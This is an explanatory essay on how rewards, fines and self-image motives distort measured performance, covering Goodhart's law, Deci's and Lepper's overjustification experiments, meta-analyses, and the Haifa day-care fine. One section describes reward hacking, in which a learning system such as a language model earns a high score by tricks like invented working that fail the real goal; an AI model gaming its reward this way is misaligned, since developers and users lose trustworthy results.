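# How self-image and intrinsic motivation distort measured performance

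## Motives, measures and what an action says about the person

People often do useful work for several reasons at once, and those reasons affect one another. Economists and psychologists study how the work changes when someone attaches a payment, a penalty or a score to it. A payment often increases the work it rewards, but in some settings it reduces it, and a score can rise while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Computer scientists face a related problem when they train programs to get a high numerical score.

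A volunteer spends her Saturday mornings at a food bank, and the manager, who is short of staff, offers her ten pounds a shift. Several motives now affect whether she comes next week. She may enjoy the work, or care that families in the town have enough to eat. This is intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake or for the good it does, apart from any payment or credit. The ten pounds is an extrinsic incentive, a reward or penalty that someone else attaches to an action. She may also like being the sort of person who gives up her Saturdays. This is a self-image motive, the wish to see oneself as a certain kind of person. The wish to be seen that way by other people, such as the neighbours who notice her going in, is a social-image motive.

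In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole use the same division to explain helpful behaviour, calling the image motive "reputational". They stress that an onlooker sees only what a person does, and that the choice reflects the sum of all her motives. An hour of sorting tins at a food bank looks the same whether the volunteer came out of kindness, for money or out of vanity. The onlooker has to infer the likely reason from the act and its circumstances. When the work is unpaid, it is fairly good evidence of concern for the hungry, since little else would explain it.

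Charities give donors lapel pins and name buildings after them, which shows that they believe in the social-image motive. Bénabou and Tirole add that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 per cent of donations, although anonymous donors get the same tax deduction as named ones. This is consistent with a wish for credit but does not prove it, because some donors may never think to ask for anonymity. The self-image motive is harder to observe because it can operate when nobody else is watching. Adam Smith described the idea in 1759, writing that people judge their own conduct as an imagined "impartial spectator" would.

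### How people learn their own motives

A self-image motive is puzzling because the volunteer presumably knows why she goes to the food bank, so it is not obvious what she could learn about herself by going. The standard answer comes from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1965, according to EBSCO's reference article *Self-perception theory (SPT)*. Bem held that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and the setting in which it occurs. They rely on this inference most when their inner cues are faint or ambiguous. A person is then in much the same position as a stranger watching her, and reasons as the stranger would: "I come here every week and nobody pays me, so I must care about this."

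Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, trace Bem's idea back to the James-Lange theory of emotions, a nineteenth-century proposal that people feel afraid, for example, because they notice themselves running. Their own version concerns the moment of choice. They suggest that a disposition such as generosity or willpower influences what a person does, but that she can find out how strong it is only by acting, not by introspection or by imagining what she would do.

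Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar conclusion by considering memory. When she decides to go, the volunteer may know how much she cares about the food bank and how much she would have preferred to stay in bed. A year later she remembers that she went, but her knowledge of those motives has faded, because actions are much easier to remember than the motives behind them. She can therefore reasonably define herself partly by her record. This differs psychologically from the earlier account, in which the person never had access to her motive. Bénabou and Tirole treat the difference as unimportant for their mathematics, because a motive that was never accessible is equivalent to one that a person forgets at once.

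The argument depends on some such gap in self-knowledge. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a survey of the economic research, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note that if a person could recall perfectly what she knew and felt when she acted, the act would add nothing to what she believes about herself. They add that memory for actions is also selective, and that people tend to remember their good behavior better than their selfish behavior. The volunteer therefore infers her character from a record that outlasts her memory of her reasons but is biased in her favor.

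A person who will later judge herself by what she did has a reason to choose her actions with that judgement in mind. Economists call this self-signalling. She chooses an action partly because it would be evidence that she has a good trait, even if the action cannot cause that trait.

### Target and measure

The food bank's manager wants the households in his town to have enough to eat. He cannot visit every kitchen, but he can count the parcels that leave the building. The outcome someone wants is the target, and the observable quantity they reward in its place is the measure. Nearly everyone who manages, teaches, funds or regulates other people depends on such a measure, and the choice is usually sensible at the time. In an ordinary month, for example, more parcels do mean more food on tables.

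The count becomes less reliable when the manager uses it to steer people. Goodhart's law states that once people come under pressure to move a measure, it becomes a worse guide to its target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces it to a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia, where Goodhart spoke on monetary targeting, then a new doctrine of managing an economy by controlling the growth of its money supply. He suggested that a reliable pattern in economic figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and later described the comment as a throwaway remark.

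Goodhart's original wording is narrower than the law that now bears his name. He was talking about statistical relationships that a central bank had observed and hoped to exploit. Later writers have applied the idea to school tests, hospital waiting times and much else, and Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) argues that it covers several distinct kinds of failure. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures hold up well under pressure, for instance when the only practical way to raise the number is to do the thing it counts. The law gives a reason to expect trouble but doesn't predict how much or how soon.

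### Three ways in which measured performance can mislead

Goodhart's law is about measures in general, without reference to self-image. Considering the image motive as well shows that a performance figure can be distorted in more than one way.

A reward can weaken other motives by obscuring why a person acts. Once the manager offers the volunteer ten pounds for her Saturday work, the neighbours cannot tell whether she comes to help or for the money, and in a year she may not be sure either. Bénabou and Tirole, whose formal model of payment rests on this doubt, describe the reward as spoiling the reputational value of the good deed. The volunteer gains ten pounds but loses some of the credit. If the credit mattered more to her than the money does, she will come less often, or keep strictly to the paid hours where she used to stay until the work was finished. A fall in other motives caused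 by an incentive is called crowding out, and it may cancel part or all of the incentive's direct effect.

The attendance sheet is accurate, but comparing attendance before and after the manager offers pay is misleading, because hours that people gave freely and hours that they sold are evidence of different things. If attendance falls, he may decide that his volunteers never cared much about the food bank, when his offer changed what it meant to turn up. If attendance rises, he may credit a growth in public spirit that has not happened. He also cannot assume in advance that paying people will backfire. Bénabou and Tirole say there is much evidence that incentives work as economists expect, particularly in ordinary workplaces, and that the task is to explain when they fail.

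Measured performance can also mislead when nobody has offered a reward. An act is a sign of a trait because people who have the trait are more likely to perform the act, but performing it does not give someone the trait. A person who wants the sign can still produce it directly, much as someone can raise the reading on a thermometer by holding it against a cup of tea. Suppose the volunteer signs up for the one Saturday when the local paper sends a photographer. Her neighbours think better of her, and perhaps she thinks better of herself, but the families on the food bank's list are no better fed than if she had come in a quiet week.

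Prelec and Bodner give further examples of acts whose only audience may be oneself: jogging in a heat wave as evidence of willpower, or giving to charity as evidence of true concern. They grant that most such acts also do some good, as when the jog slightly improves the runner's fitness. But they claim that this small benefit does not fully explain the motive, and that what an act reveals about a person need not be proportional to its practical effect. Someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when no one is looking has shown himself to be a thief as surely as if he had taken the whole plate. By the same reasoning, a small kindness can greatly improve a person's opinion of himself while doing very little for anyone else. The effect is stronger because he will remember the kindness more readily than the wish for credit that prompted it.

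The image motive can also lower performance. Prelec and Bodner discuss self-handicapping, in which a student sleeps or prepares too little before an examination. He can then blame a failure on lack of preparation or credit a pass to talent. Because he gives up marks to protect his belief in his own ability, his result understates what he could have done. An examiner who treats it as a measure of ability will underestimate him, and no change in the marking scheme would correct the error.

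The remaining kind of distortion requires only that a measure differ somewhere from its target and that people be under pressure to raise it, whether or not they care about their image. Suppose the manager starts paying by the parcel. A packer can now earn more by working faster, which serves the target, or by splitting one family's groceries between two parcels, which does not. At first most of the increase may come from honest effort. But packers can only work so fast, and splitting an order takes almost no work, so further pressure tends to lead to more splitting. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general pattern as over-optimisation, in which a metric that can improve a system is pushed so far that pushing it further is useless or harmful.

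The packer may know what he is doing, or he may have come to think that the food bank's purpose is to produce parcels, a confusion that accounting researchers call surrogation. The count can also rise without anyone deciding to cheat. If a charity with fifty branches closes the ten with the lowest parcel counts every year, the branches that happen to use small boxes will tend to survive, and the average count will rise after a few years.

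These routes can operate together and call for different remedies, but the ones responsible cannot be identified from a rising or falling figure alone. Weighing the parcels would stop the box-splitting, but it would not bring back a volunteer who stayed away because the fee made her look mercenary. Keeping the photographer out would discourage a volunteer who came to impress the neighbours, but would have less effect on one who came to impress herself.

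### Reward hacking in learning systems

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns from scores on its actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. During training, the program tries an action, and a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. This cycle repeats many times. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text the model writes in reply.

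The score has to come from somewhere, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, describe three common sources. Developers may ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They may let another AI system do the comparing. Or they may use an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. When the score comes from a reward model, training usually includes a penalty as well. The policy is adjusted to maximise

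average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where β sets how heavily the procedure penalises drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour.

In each case the score is a measure and the developer's real aim is the target. Wang and colleagues write r*(x, y) for the true value of answer y to prompt x, which nobody observes directly, and r̃(x, y) for the score the training procedure uses. They call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap. A gap does no harm if the score still ranks answers in the right order. Suppose a careful reader would give a sound answer 9 out of 10 and a confident but mistaken one 3. A scoring program that gives them 4 and 1 scores both too low, but training will still favour the sound answer. If the program gives them 7 and 8, training will favour the mistaken one.

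Reward hacking occurs when a learning system gets a high measured reward in a way that fails the target. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and others, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the imperfect score lowers expected performance on the true objective. Under the looser definition, a program that earns full marks by a trick has hacked its reward even if it could never do the task and so had no performance to lose.

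Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a high score from the reward model generally does go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model being trained towards answers that were rare in the reward model's own training examples, where the score is least reliable. Automatic checks have a different weakness, because they cover so little of the work. A check that looks only at the final result of a mathematical problem gives the same mark to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. If the guess is easier to produce, nothing in the training favours the derivation.

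## Rewarding people for puzzles and drawings they already enjoyed

A food-bank volunteer has several motives at once, which makes it hard to tell how a payment affects any one of them. Around 1970 psychologists began to study the question with simpler activities that people do for fun, such as puzzles and drawing. They added a reward, took it away and recorded what people did next.

Most experimental psychologists of the time were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), a history and critique of the early experiments, behaviourists expected people to do more of an activity while the reward lasted, then gradually return to their earlier level once it stopped. Edward Deci, a social psychologist whose experiments came out of his doctoral research, predicted a fall below the earlier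 level. Animal research gave his prediction some support, as Harry Harlow and others had observed around 1950 that outside rewards could disrupt play and exploration in primates. Psychologists now use the term "overjustification effect" for a loss of interest in an activity after an expected reward has given people an outside reason to do it.

### Deci's experiments with money and praise

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported two laboratory experiments with 24 undergraduates each and a field experiment with eight. In the best known experiment, students attended three laboratory sessions on different days and worked on Soma, a puzzle in which three-dimensional pieces fit together to match pictured shapes. Twelve students worked without pay throughout. The other twelve received a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and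 then learned that there was not enough money to pay them for the third.

Deci wanted to measure students' interest without asking them about it. In the middle of each session, the experimenter told the student to do as he liked and left the room for eight minutes, supposedly to select more materials. The student could read magazines or work on more puzzles, and an observer secretly timed how long he spent on the puzzles. Deci reasoned that someone who carries on with no pay, no instructions and apparently no audience must want to. Later researchers adopted this free-choice period as their standard measure of intrinsic motivation.

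The students might have tired of the puzzles or warmed to them over three sessions in any case, so Deci compared the change in the paid group with the change in the unpaid group. Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, a review of research on rewards in education, gives the calculation and its result:

(paid group: session 3 − session 1) − (unpaid group: session 3 − session 1) = −77.6 seconds

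Relative to the unpaid students, those who had earned money gave up about a sixth of the eight-minute break.

This is weak evidence by itself. Ryan and colleagues are sympathetic to Deci's work, since Richard Ryan developed much of the later theory with him, yet they call the result only marginally significant and say a journal would very likely reject such a paper today. The two groups already differed in the first session, before anyone had mentioned money. Students may also have suspected that they should keep working during the break, because it came halfway through a session. Calder was among the early critics of Deci's methods, in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (1975).

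Like any proxy, the free-choice measure can also reflect something other than what it is meant to measure. A student who failed to solve a puzzle may spend the break on it to prove to himself that he is clever, and the observer would record this self-image motive as interest in the puzzle.

In Deci's field experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks, and then the money ran out. Over the following weeks, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the previously paid team improved little and tended to miss more shifts. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable because speed also depends on practice and skill. With only four students per team, one or two having a bad term could have produced much of the difference.

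Deci's remaining experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise in place of money. The experimenter told some students that they had done very well or, when they failed a puzzle, that it was a hard one and they had been making good progress. Over the sessions, interest held steady among the students who were praised and declined among the others. In follow-up studies the next year, Deci paid some students for turning up, regardless of what they did with the puzzles, and found no loss of interest. In one of these studies, praise raised interest among the men but not the women, which he had not predicted.

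### The promised certificate and the surprise certificate

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the other classic experiment in 1973. They studied children aged 40 to 64 months at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus, all of whom they had seen choose to draw with felt-tip pens during free play. They randomly assigned the children to three groups. An adult showed the first group a "Good Player" certificate and promised them one for drawing. The second group drew without any promise and received the same certificate as a surprise afterward. The third group drew and received nothing.

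One to two weeks later, the pens were back on a classroom table among the school's other activities, and nobody offered a reward. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing. Children who had worked for a promised certificate averaged 8.6 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had received none and about 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise. The promise also seems to have affected the drawings. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski note in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* that children who expected an award drew less interesting pictures.

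The surprise certificate makes this a much better experiment than a simple comparison between reward and no reward. If receiving a prize made later drawing without one disappointing, the surprised children should also have lost interest. A behaviourist might have expected the same result in both groups, because each drew, received a certificate and later found that drawing no longer earned one. The groups differed only in what the children knew while they were drawing. Any explanation therefore has to account for why a reward does harm when a person expects it during the activity, and little or none when it arrives unexpectedly afterwards.

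Another possible explanation is that children who expected a certificate hurried and had less fun drawing that day. They could then have avoided the pens later because they remembered a disappointing session, without having inferred anything about why they drew.

### Two psychological explanations

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett applied Bem's self-perception theory to the children's drawing. A child who draws without being promised anything can only conclude that she does it because she likes drawing. If she is promised a certificate, she has a second, more obvious reason, so when she next sees the pens, she thinks of drawing as something people do for a prize. A surprise certificate does not have this effect, because it cannot have been her reason for drawing.

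Deci's explanation, which he called cognitive evaluation theory, concerns how the reward feels. He drew on the psychologist Richard de Charms's idea that people like to feel that they are the origin of their own actions and dislike feeling like pawns, and on Robert White's idea that people need to have an effect on their surroundings. In Deci's theory, every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational aspect. If the controlling aspect is more prominent, the person feels that other people are making her do the activity, and her interest falls. Her interest rises if the informational aspect is more prominent and she learns from the reward that she is good at the activity. The theory also accounts for the nursery-school result, because a surprise reward exerts no control over work that is already complete.

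Economists have proposed other explanations. An offer of payment may reveal that the employer or parent thinks the task is unpleasant, or it may make it harder for a person to infer her own motives from her behavior.

Both psychological explanations fit the classic experiments, but they differ on praise. On the self-perception account, praise is mostly harmless, because people seldom expect it and it rarely looks like the reason for what they did. But that account gives no particular reason for praise to increase interest. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts an increase if the praise conveys competence and does not feel like pressure. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983), in *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own with 96 college students working on puzzles. The effect of a reward depended on whether its controlling or its informational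 side was more noticeable. Praise increased interest only when the experimenter delivered it in an informational way.

A reward can't undermine much interest in a dull task, because there was little to begin with. Someone paid to stuff envelopes can conclude, usually correctly, that she did it for the money. Neither account predicts much loss of interest here, and cognitive evaluation theory allows for a gain if she learns from the reward that she has done well.

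Bem's theory became known partly for how it explained the opposite situation, in which people have too little outside reason for what they do. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students turn pegs on a board for a long time and then asked them to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Students paid a small sum to say this later rated the task more highly than students paid a large one. In Bem's reading, the small sum was too little to explain the claim, so the students concluded that they must have meant it. Festinger instead proposed that saying something false for so little money caused discomfort, which the students relieved by changing their minds about the task.

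Such experiments often don't show which mental process produced the result. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, programmed simulated participants to reason according to Bem's theory, Festinger's theory or a later variant. After considerable adjustment, all three kinds reproduced the result of the peg experiment. Matyas and colleagues did not simulate rewards for enjoyable activities, but the same difficulty arises there. A child may avoid the pens because she has misread her own motives or because she resents having been managed, and her behaviour looks the same to an observer in either case.

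The two accounts differ most over rewards for doing a task well. A prize for the best drawing is at least as obvious a reason for drawing as a prize for any drawing, so self-perception theory suggests that it will reduce a child's interest at least as much. In cognitive evaluation theory, the prize for quality both puts pressure on the child and shows her that she draws well, so it could lower or raise her interest. Ryan, Mims and Koestner found that earlier experiments had produced both results. This theory is harder to refute, because a researcher who decides after the experiment whether a prize was controlling or informative can explain any outcome. Testing it requires measuring or varying those aspects independently.

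Self-perception theory implies that effective rewards should undermine interest most, because a reward that changes what someone does gives them the best grounds for concluding "I did it for the reward". In *Reinforcement, behaviour constraint, and the overjustification effect*, Williams reviewed the experiments and concluded that they suggested the opposite.

Later studies covered more activities but did not settle which explanation is correct. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that toddlers of about 20 months helped an adult with a dropped or out-of-reach object nearly 90 per cent of the time. Toddlers who had received a toy cube for each act of help later helped less than those who had received praise or no response. It seems somewhat unlikely that a child of that age would review her past conduct and infer a motive from it, which perhaps favours an explanation based on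 feeling.

In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played an enjoyable stopwatch game. One group earned money for each success, and the other received a comparable sum unexpectedly. In a later session without pay, the group that had worked for money showed less activity in the striatum and midbrain, regions that respond to reward. Its members also played the game less during breaks. The scans make it less likely that the players were merely sulking about the lost money in front of the experimenter, but they don't distinguish between the two psychological explanations, because both predict that players will value the game less.

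### The dispute over the average effect

By the 1990s there were about a hundred experiments of this kind, and psychologists turned to meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce published the first meta-analysis to cause a public argument. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) reports that Cameron and Pierce found the undermining effect to be minimal and of little consequence for educational policy, and it rejects both claims. In 1996 Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the harmful effect of rewards a myth.

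Researchers on both sides reported their results as d, the average of the rewarded group minus the average of the unrewarded group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). A negative d means that the reward reduced interest. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.4 means that about 66 per cent of unrewarded people spend longer on the activity than the average rewarded person does.

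Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 studies and found a d of −0.24 for all rewards and −0.36 for tangible rewards that people expected. They argued that Cameron and her colleagues had reached a different answer because of how they had assembled the data, and identified incorrect values and miscategorised studies. Lavorata reports that they also objected that the 1994 analysis discarded about 20 per cent of the effects. Analysts often remove extreme values so that a few odd studies do not dominate an average. But if rewards did the most damage in those extreme studies, removing them also removes much of the effect the analysis is meant to detect.

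The two sides also disagreed about which experiments should be pooled. Cameron and Pierce had combined interesting tasks with dull ones, although the theory predicts that rewards reduce interest only in tasks people already find interesting. Pooling different rewards causes a similar problem. Suppose ten experiments on praise give a d of +0.33 and ten on payment for taking part give −0.42. The average of all twenty is about −0.05, and a reader who sees only that figure would conclude that rewards make no difference.

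Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with a larger review that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. They found that rewards increased later engagement with dull tasks. With interesting tasks, praise increased later engagement, but tangible rewards reduced it when people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. These findings are much closer to Deci's position than the word "myth" suggests. The two groups still disagreed mainly about rewards for good performance, which Cameron's group found harmless or helpful and Deci's group found harmful.

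The 1999 review is more disputed than Ryan and colleagues suggest when they say it met no significant challenge. In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation*, Lehtivuori (2023) describes the question as still unsettled and attributes this partly to conflicting meta-analyses. Lehtivuori's analysis combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments and used the same reward categories as the 1999 review. It treated what participants did in the free-choice period separately from how interesting they said the task was.

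| Type of reward | Free-choice behaviour: Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Free-choice behaviour: Lehtivuori | Stated interest: Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | −0.24 | −0.28 | no clear effect |
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | not significant |
| For doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Unexpected | not significant | −0.04, not significant | not significant |
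| Unconnected with the task | not significant | +0.10, not significant | not significant |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |

The two analyses agree closely on behaviour, although they share many experiments and so are not independent. Both show the contrast between expected and unexpected rewards, on which much of the theory depends. Both also show a benefit from praise, though Lehtivuori found that its size varied with age.

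The mixed results for rewards tied to quality help explain why the old argument lasted so long. People who received these rewards later spent less time on the task than unrewarded people, but rated it slightly more interesting. Cognitive evaluation theory can explain both results, because a reward for quality both pressures and flatters people. A simpler reading is that the two measures record different things. Someone may sincerely call a puzzle interesting and still prefer to read a magazine once the paid session is over.

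The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact effect sizes. Lehtivuori included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, which are more likely to accept a striking result than a null one, and combining small published studies cannot recover the unpublished ones. The studies in the 1999 review, and many of those in Lehtivuori's, also predate the common use of preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing the data. Selective reporting may have exaggerated the pattern too, because many of the researchers expected praise to help and payment to hurt. A large preregistered replication of the nursery-school experiment would be more informative than another average of the old results.

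### Performance while the reward lasts

The free-choice experiments measure interest after a reward has ended. Deci never denied that money can make people work harder while it is on offer, which may be what an employer mostly cares about. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) combined 40 years of research on how incentives and intrinsic motivation relate to performance. They found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less to performance when an incentive depended directly on that performance.

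These are mostly associations, and they do not prove that making people more interested would improve the quality of their work. They are consistent with the less interesting pictures that children in Lepper's study drew for a certificate. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski accept that rewards can raise performance even when people are already interested, but they say it is unclear whether the rewards increase that interest or add a separate motive. A manager who pays by quantity and measures only quantity will see the gain but miss any loss of quality, and the loss of interest may not appear until he stops paying.

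Workplace studies show a much weaker link between rewards and lower intrinsic motivation than laboratory studies do. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and correlated their rewards with how intrinsically motivated they said they were. The correlation for performance-related pay, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.05. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the results varied widely between workplaces. The correlation was −0.10 where employees felt that the pay was more a means of control than a source of information. Basic salary and positive feedback each had a correlation of 0.19. These correlations don't show cause and effect, because interested employees may win more praise and better salaries, and people who like performance pay may look for jobs that offer it.

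Some of the gap between laboratory and workplace results comes from the studies' design. An experimenter offers a reward for a puzzle, withdraws the reward and soon afterwards watches the person with the same puzzle. A workplace survey asks people about their whole job while they are still being rewarded. An employee who gets a bonus every year has not had it withdrawn, as Deci withdrew the reward in his third session, so the survey cannot show whether she would lose interest if the bonus stopped.

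Bardach and Murayama argue in *The role of rewards in motivation* that the evidence on rewards and students' motivation is mixed enough for researchers to stop dividing motives into two opposed kinds. They prefer a framework in which gaining knowledge is itself a reward that leads people to seek more of it. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski would keep a distinction but draw it differently. They object that psychologists usually equate intrinsic motivation with enjoying an activity, which implies that nobody can be intrinsically motivated to do anything unpleasant. Their example is a primary-school teacher who wants her pupils to learn and wants to be the person who teaches them. She may find much of her work tiring, and watching whether people play with puzzles in a free-choice period gives little idea of how a bonus would affect her motivation.

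## Fining parents who collect their children late

The experiments with puzzles and drawings rewarded people for doing something they liked. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field study of a seemingly simpler case, a fine for a nuisance, in which parents were late more often after the fine was introduced. This contradicts what economists and legal scholars call the deterrence hypothesis, which implies that people will be late less often if lateness costs money.

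### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

Between January and June 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The centres' contracts with parents did not mention any consequence for lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 new Israeli shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected after ten past four. The owner added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who stayed behind got none of it. After twelve weeks the centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted for four more weeks. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the figures for the individual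 centres.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Each centre had about 34 children attending five days a week, so the increase was from roughly one late collection in 20 to one in nine, and most parents still came on time.

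Late arrivals rose at all six centres with the fine, by between 5 and 13 a week, while none of the other four had a rise of even one. If the fine had made no difference, a random draw of six centres from the ten would pick exactly the six with the largest rises only once in 210 times. But the study was small and covered one neighbourhood, and the researchers left out two further centres because their records were incomplete. They also counted late arrivals rather than how late each parent was, so the figures do not show how much extra time the teachers worked.

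### Why the parents came later, and kept coming later

The paper's title explains the result: parents treated the fine as a price. Before the fine, a parent may have thought of the waiting teacher as a kind person whose patience she should not abuse. Afterwards, the teacher's time was something she could buy cheaply. Parents rarely came after half past four, so ten shekels bought up to half an hour, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In a conference paper that revisits the study, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call this explanation intuitively powerful and say that the fine crowded out the parents' earlier social motives.

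This explanation fits the rise in lateness better than it fits what happened after the fine ended. Waiting was then a favour again, so parents should have gone back to limiting how often they came late. Lateness stayed high, and to explain this Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They conceded that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

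Their other explanation assumes only that parents are selfish and reason well. Before the fine, a parent did not know what would happen if she were late too often. A strict owner might expel her child, while a mild one could at most charge a small fee. When the fine appeared, parents concluded that the owner was mild and that ten shekels was the worst penalty they faced. They tested this by coming late more often over three or four weeks, and nothing else happened. Cancelling the fine did not make the owner look stricter, so parents had no reason to become more punctual again.

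Gneezy and Rustichini said their data could not rule out either explanation. They also noted that lateness may sustain itself, because once one parent is late, a teacher has to stay anyway, and the next late parent adds almost nothing to her burden. A brief rise in lateness after the fine was introduced could therefore have become a lasting habit among parents at a centre.

The notice may have mattered as well as the fine. It began by telling parents that some of them had been coming late, which those who always came on time may not have known. The economist Dirk Sliwka has proposed that people who like to conform can lose motivation when an incentive reveals that others are unmotivated. No centre in Haifa put up the notice without the fine, so the study cannot separate their effects.

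These findings do not show that fines generally fail. "A Fine Is a Price" predicts that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. It also notes that many American centres announce a fine proportional to the delay when the year starts, and seem to have few late parents.

### When an offer of money is bad news

The Haifa parents may have learned something about the owner from the penalty she chose. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, built a more general model on this idea, in which a person learns about a task, or about his own ability, from the reward someone offers him. They call the person who sets the reward the principal and the person who does the work the agent. An agent who knows everything relevant will do the task if

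θ(V + b) ≥ c

where θ is the probability that he succeeds if he tries, V is what success is worth to him, b is the bonus he gets for succeeding, and c is the cost of trying, including any boredom. Here a bonus can only help. Now suppose that the principal knows how unpleasant the task is, and the agent has only a vague impression of his own, σ. The condition becomes

θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b]

The right-hand side is the cost the agent expects, given his impression and the bonus offered. The bonus now appears on both sides. It makes success worth more, but it may also raise the cost he expects.

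A larger bonus makes a task look worse because a sensible principal offers more when he expects the agent to be reluctant. A father who knows that a job is tedious suspects that his son has some idea of this too and will refuse without extra money, whereas he can risk offering little for a pleasant job. Bénabou and Tirole prove that in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, larger bonuses go with less attractive tasks. A larger bonus still makes the agent more likely to try now, but it lowers his opinion of the task. The same reasoning applies when the principal knows more than the agent about the agent's ability, which is the case that came first in an earlier version of the paper, *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2000).

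Suppose a girl is deciding whether to prepare for an examination that she cannot pass without preparing. Passing is worth £60 to her and £100 to her mother, and the effort of preparing is as bad for her as losing £40. Preparing gives her a 0.8 probability of passing if she is able and 0.4 if she is weak. Her mother knows which she is, but the girl can only guess from her earlier schoolwork.

If girls knew their own ability, an able girl would prepare without a bonus, because 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is more than 40. A weak girl would not, because 0.4 × 60 = 24, but a promise of £40 for passing would be just enough to persuade her, since 0.4 × (60 + 40) = 40.

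When the model has two levels of ability, mothers of able girls offer nothing, while mothers of weak girls sometimes promise the £40 and sometimes offer nothing. A girl who hears no offer can therefore hope that she is able, and she prepares if her hunch is good enough. With these numbers, 60 per cent of weak girls who hear no offer prepare. Mothers of weak girls then expect the same payoff whether they offer nothing (0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24) or promise the bonus (0.4 × (100 − 40) = 24).

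A weak girl whose mother promises her £40 will certainly prepare. But she also learns that she is weak, because only weak girls get this offer. If there is no bonus for the next examination, preparing is worth £24 to her and costs £40, so she stops. The bonus raised her chance of preparing from 60 to 100 per cent while it lasted, then cut it to zero. Real effects would be less extreme, because real parents know less than this mother and ability varies by degrees.

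The example also shows how pass rates could mislead a school. Girls with a bonus pass 40 per cent of the time, while able girls, who have no bonus, pass nearly 80 per cent if nearly all of them prepare. A school that compared the two groups would conclude that bonuses do harm, even though the bonus raised a weak girl's chance of passing from 24 to 40 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole warn of this mistake, which arises because people who set rewards offer the most to those who would otherwise be least likely to work.

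The model applies only when the principal knows something that the agent does not and is more tempted to offer a reward when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why hidden costs of rewards are less controversial in schools than in workplaces, where everyone with the same job description usually gets the same terms and much about the job is public. The model is also consistent with the finding that a surprise certificate did no harm in the nursery-school experiment. Nobody had promised the certificate, so it could not reveal any doubt about whether the child would draw, and she may even have taken it as a sign that an adult admired the result.

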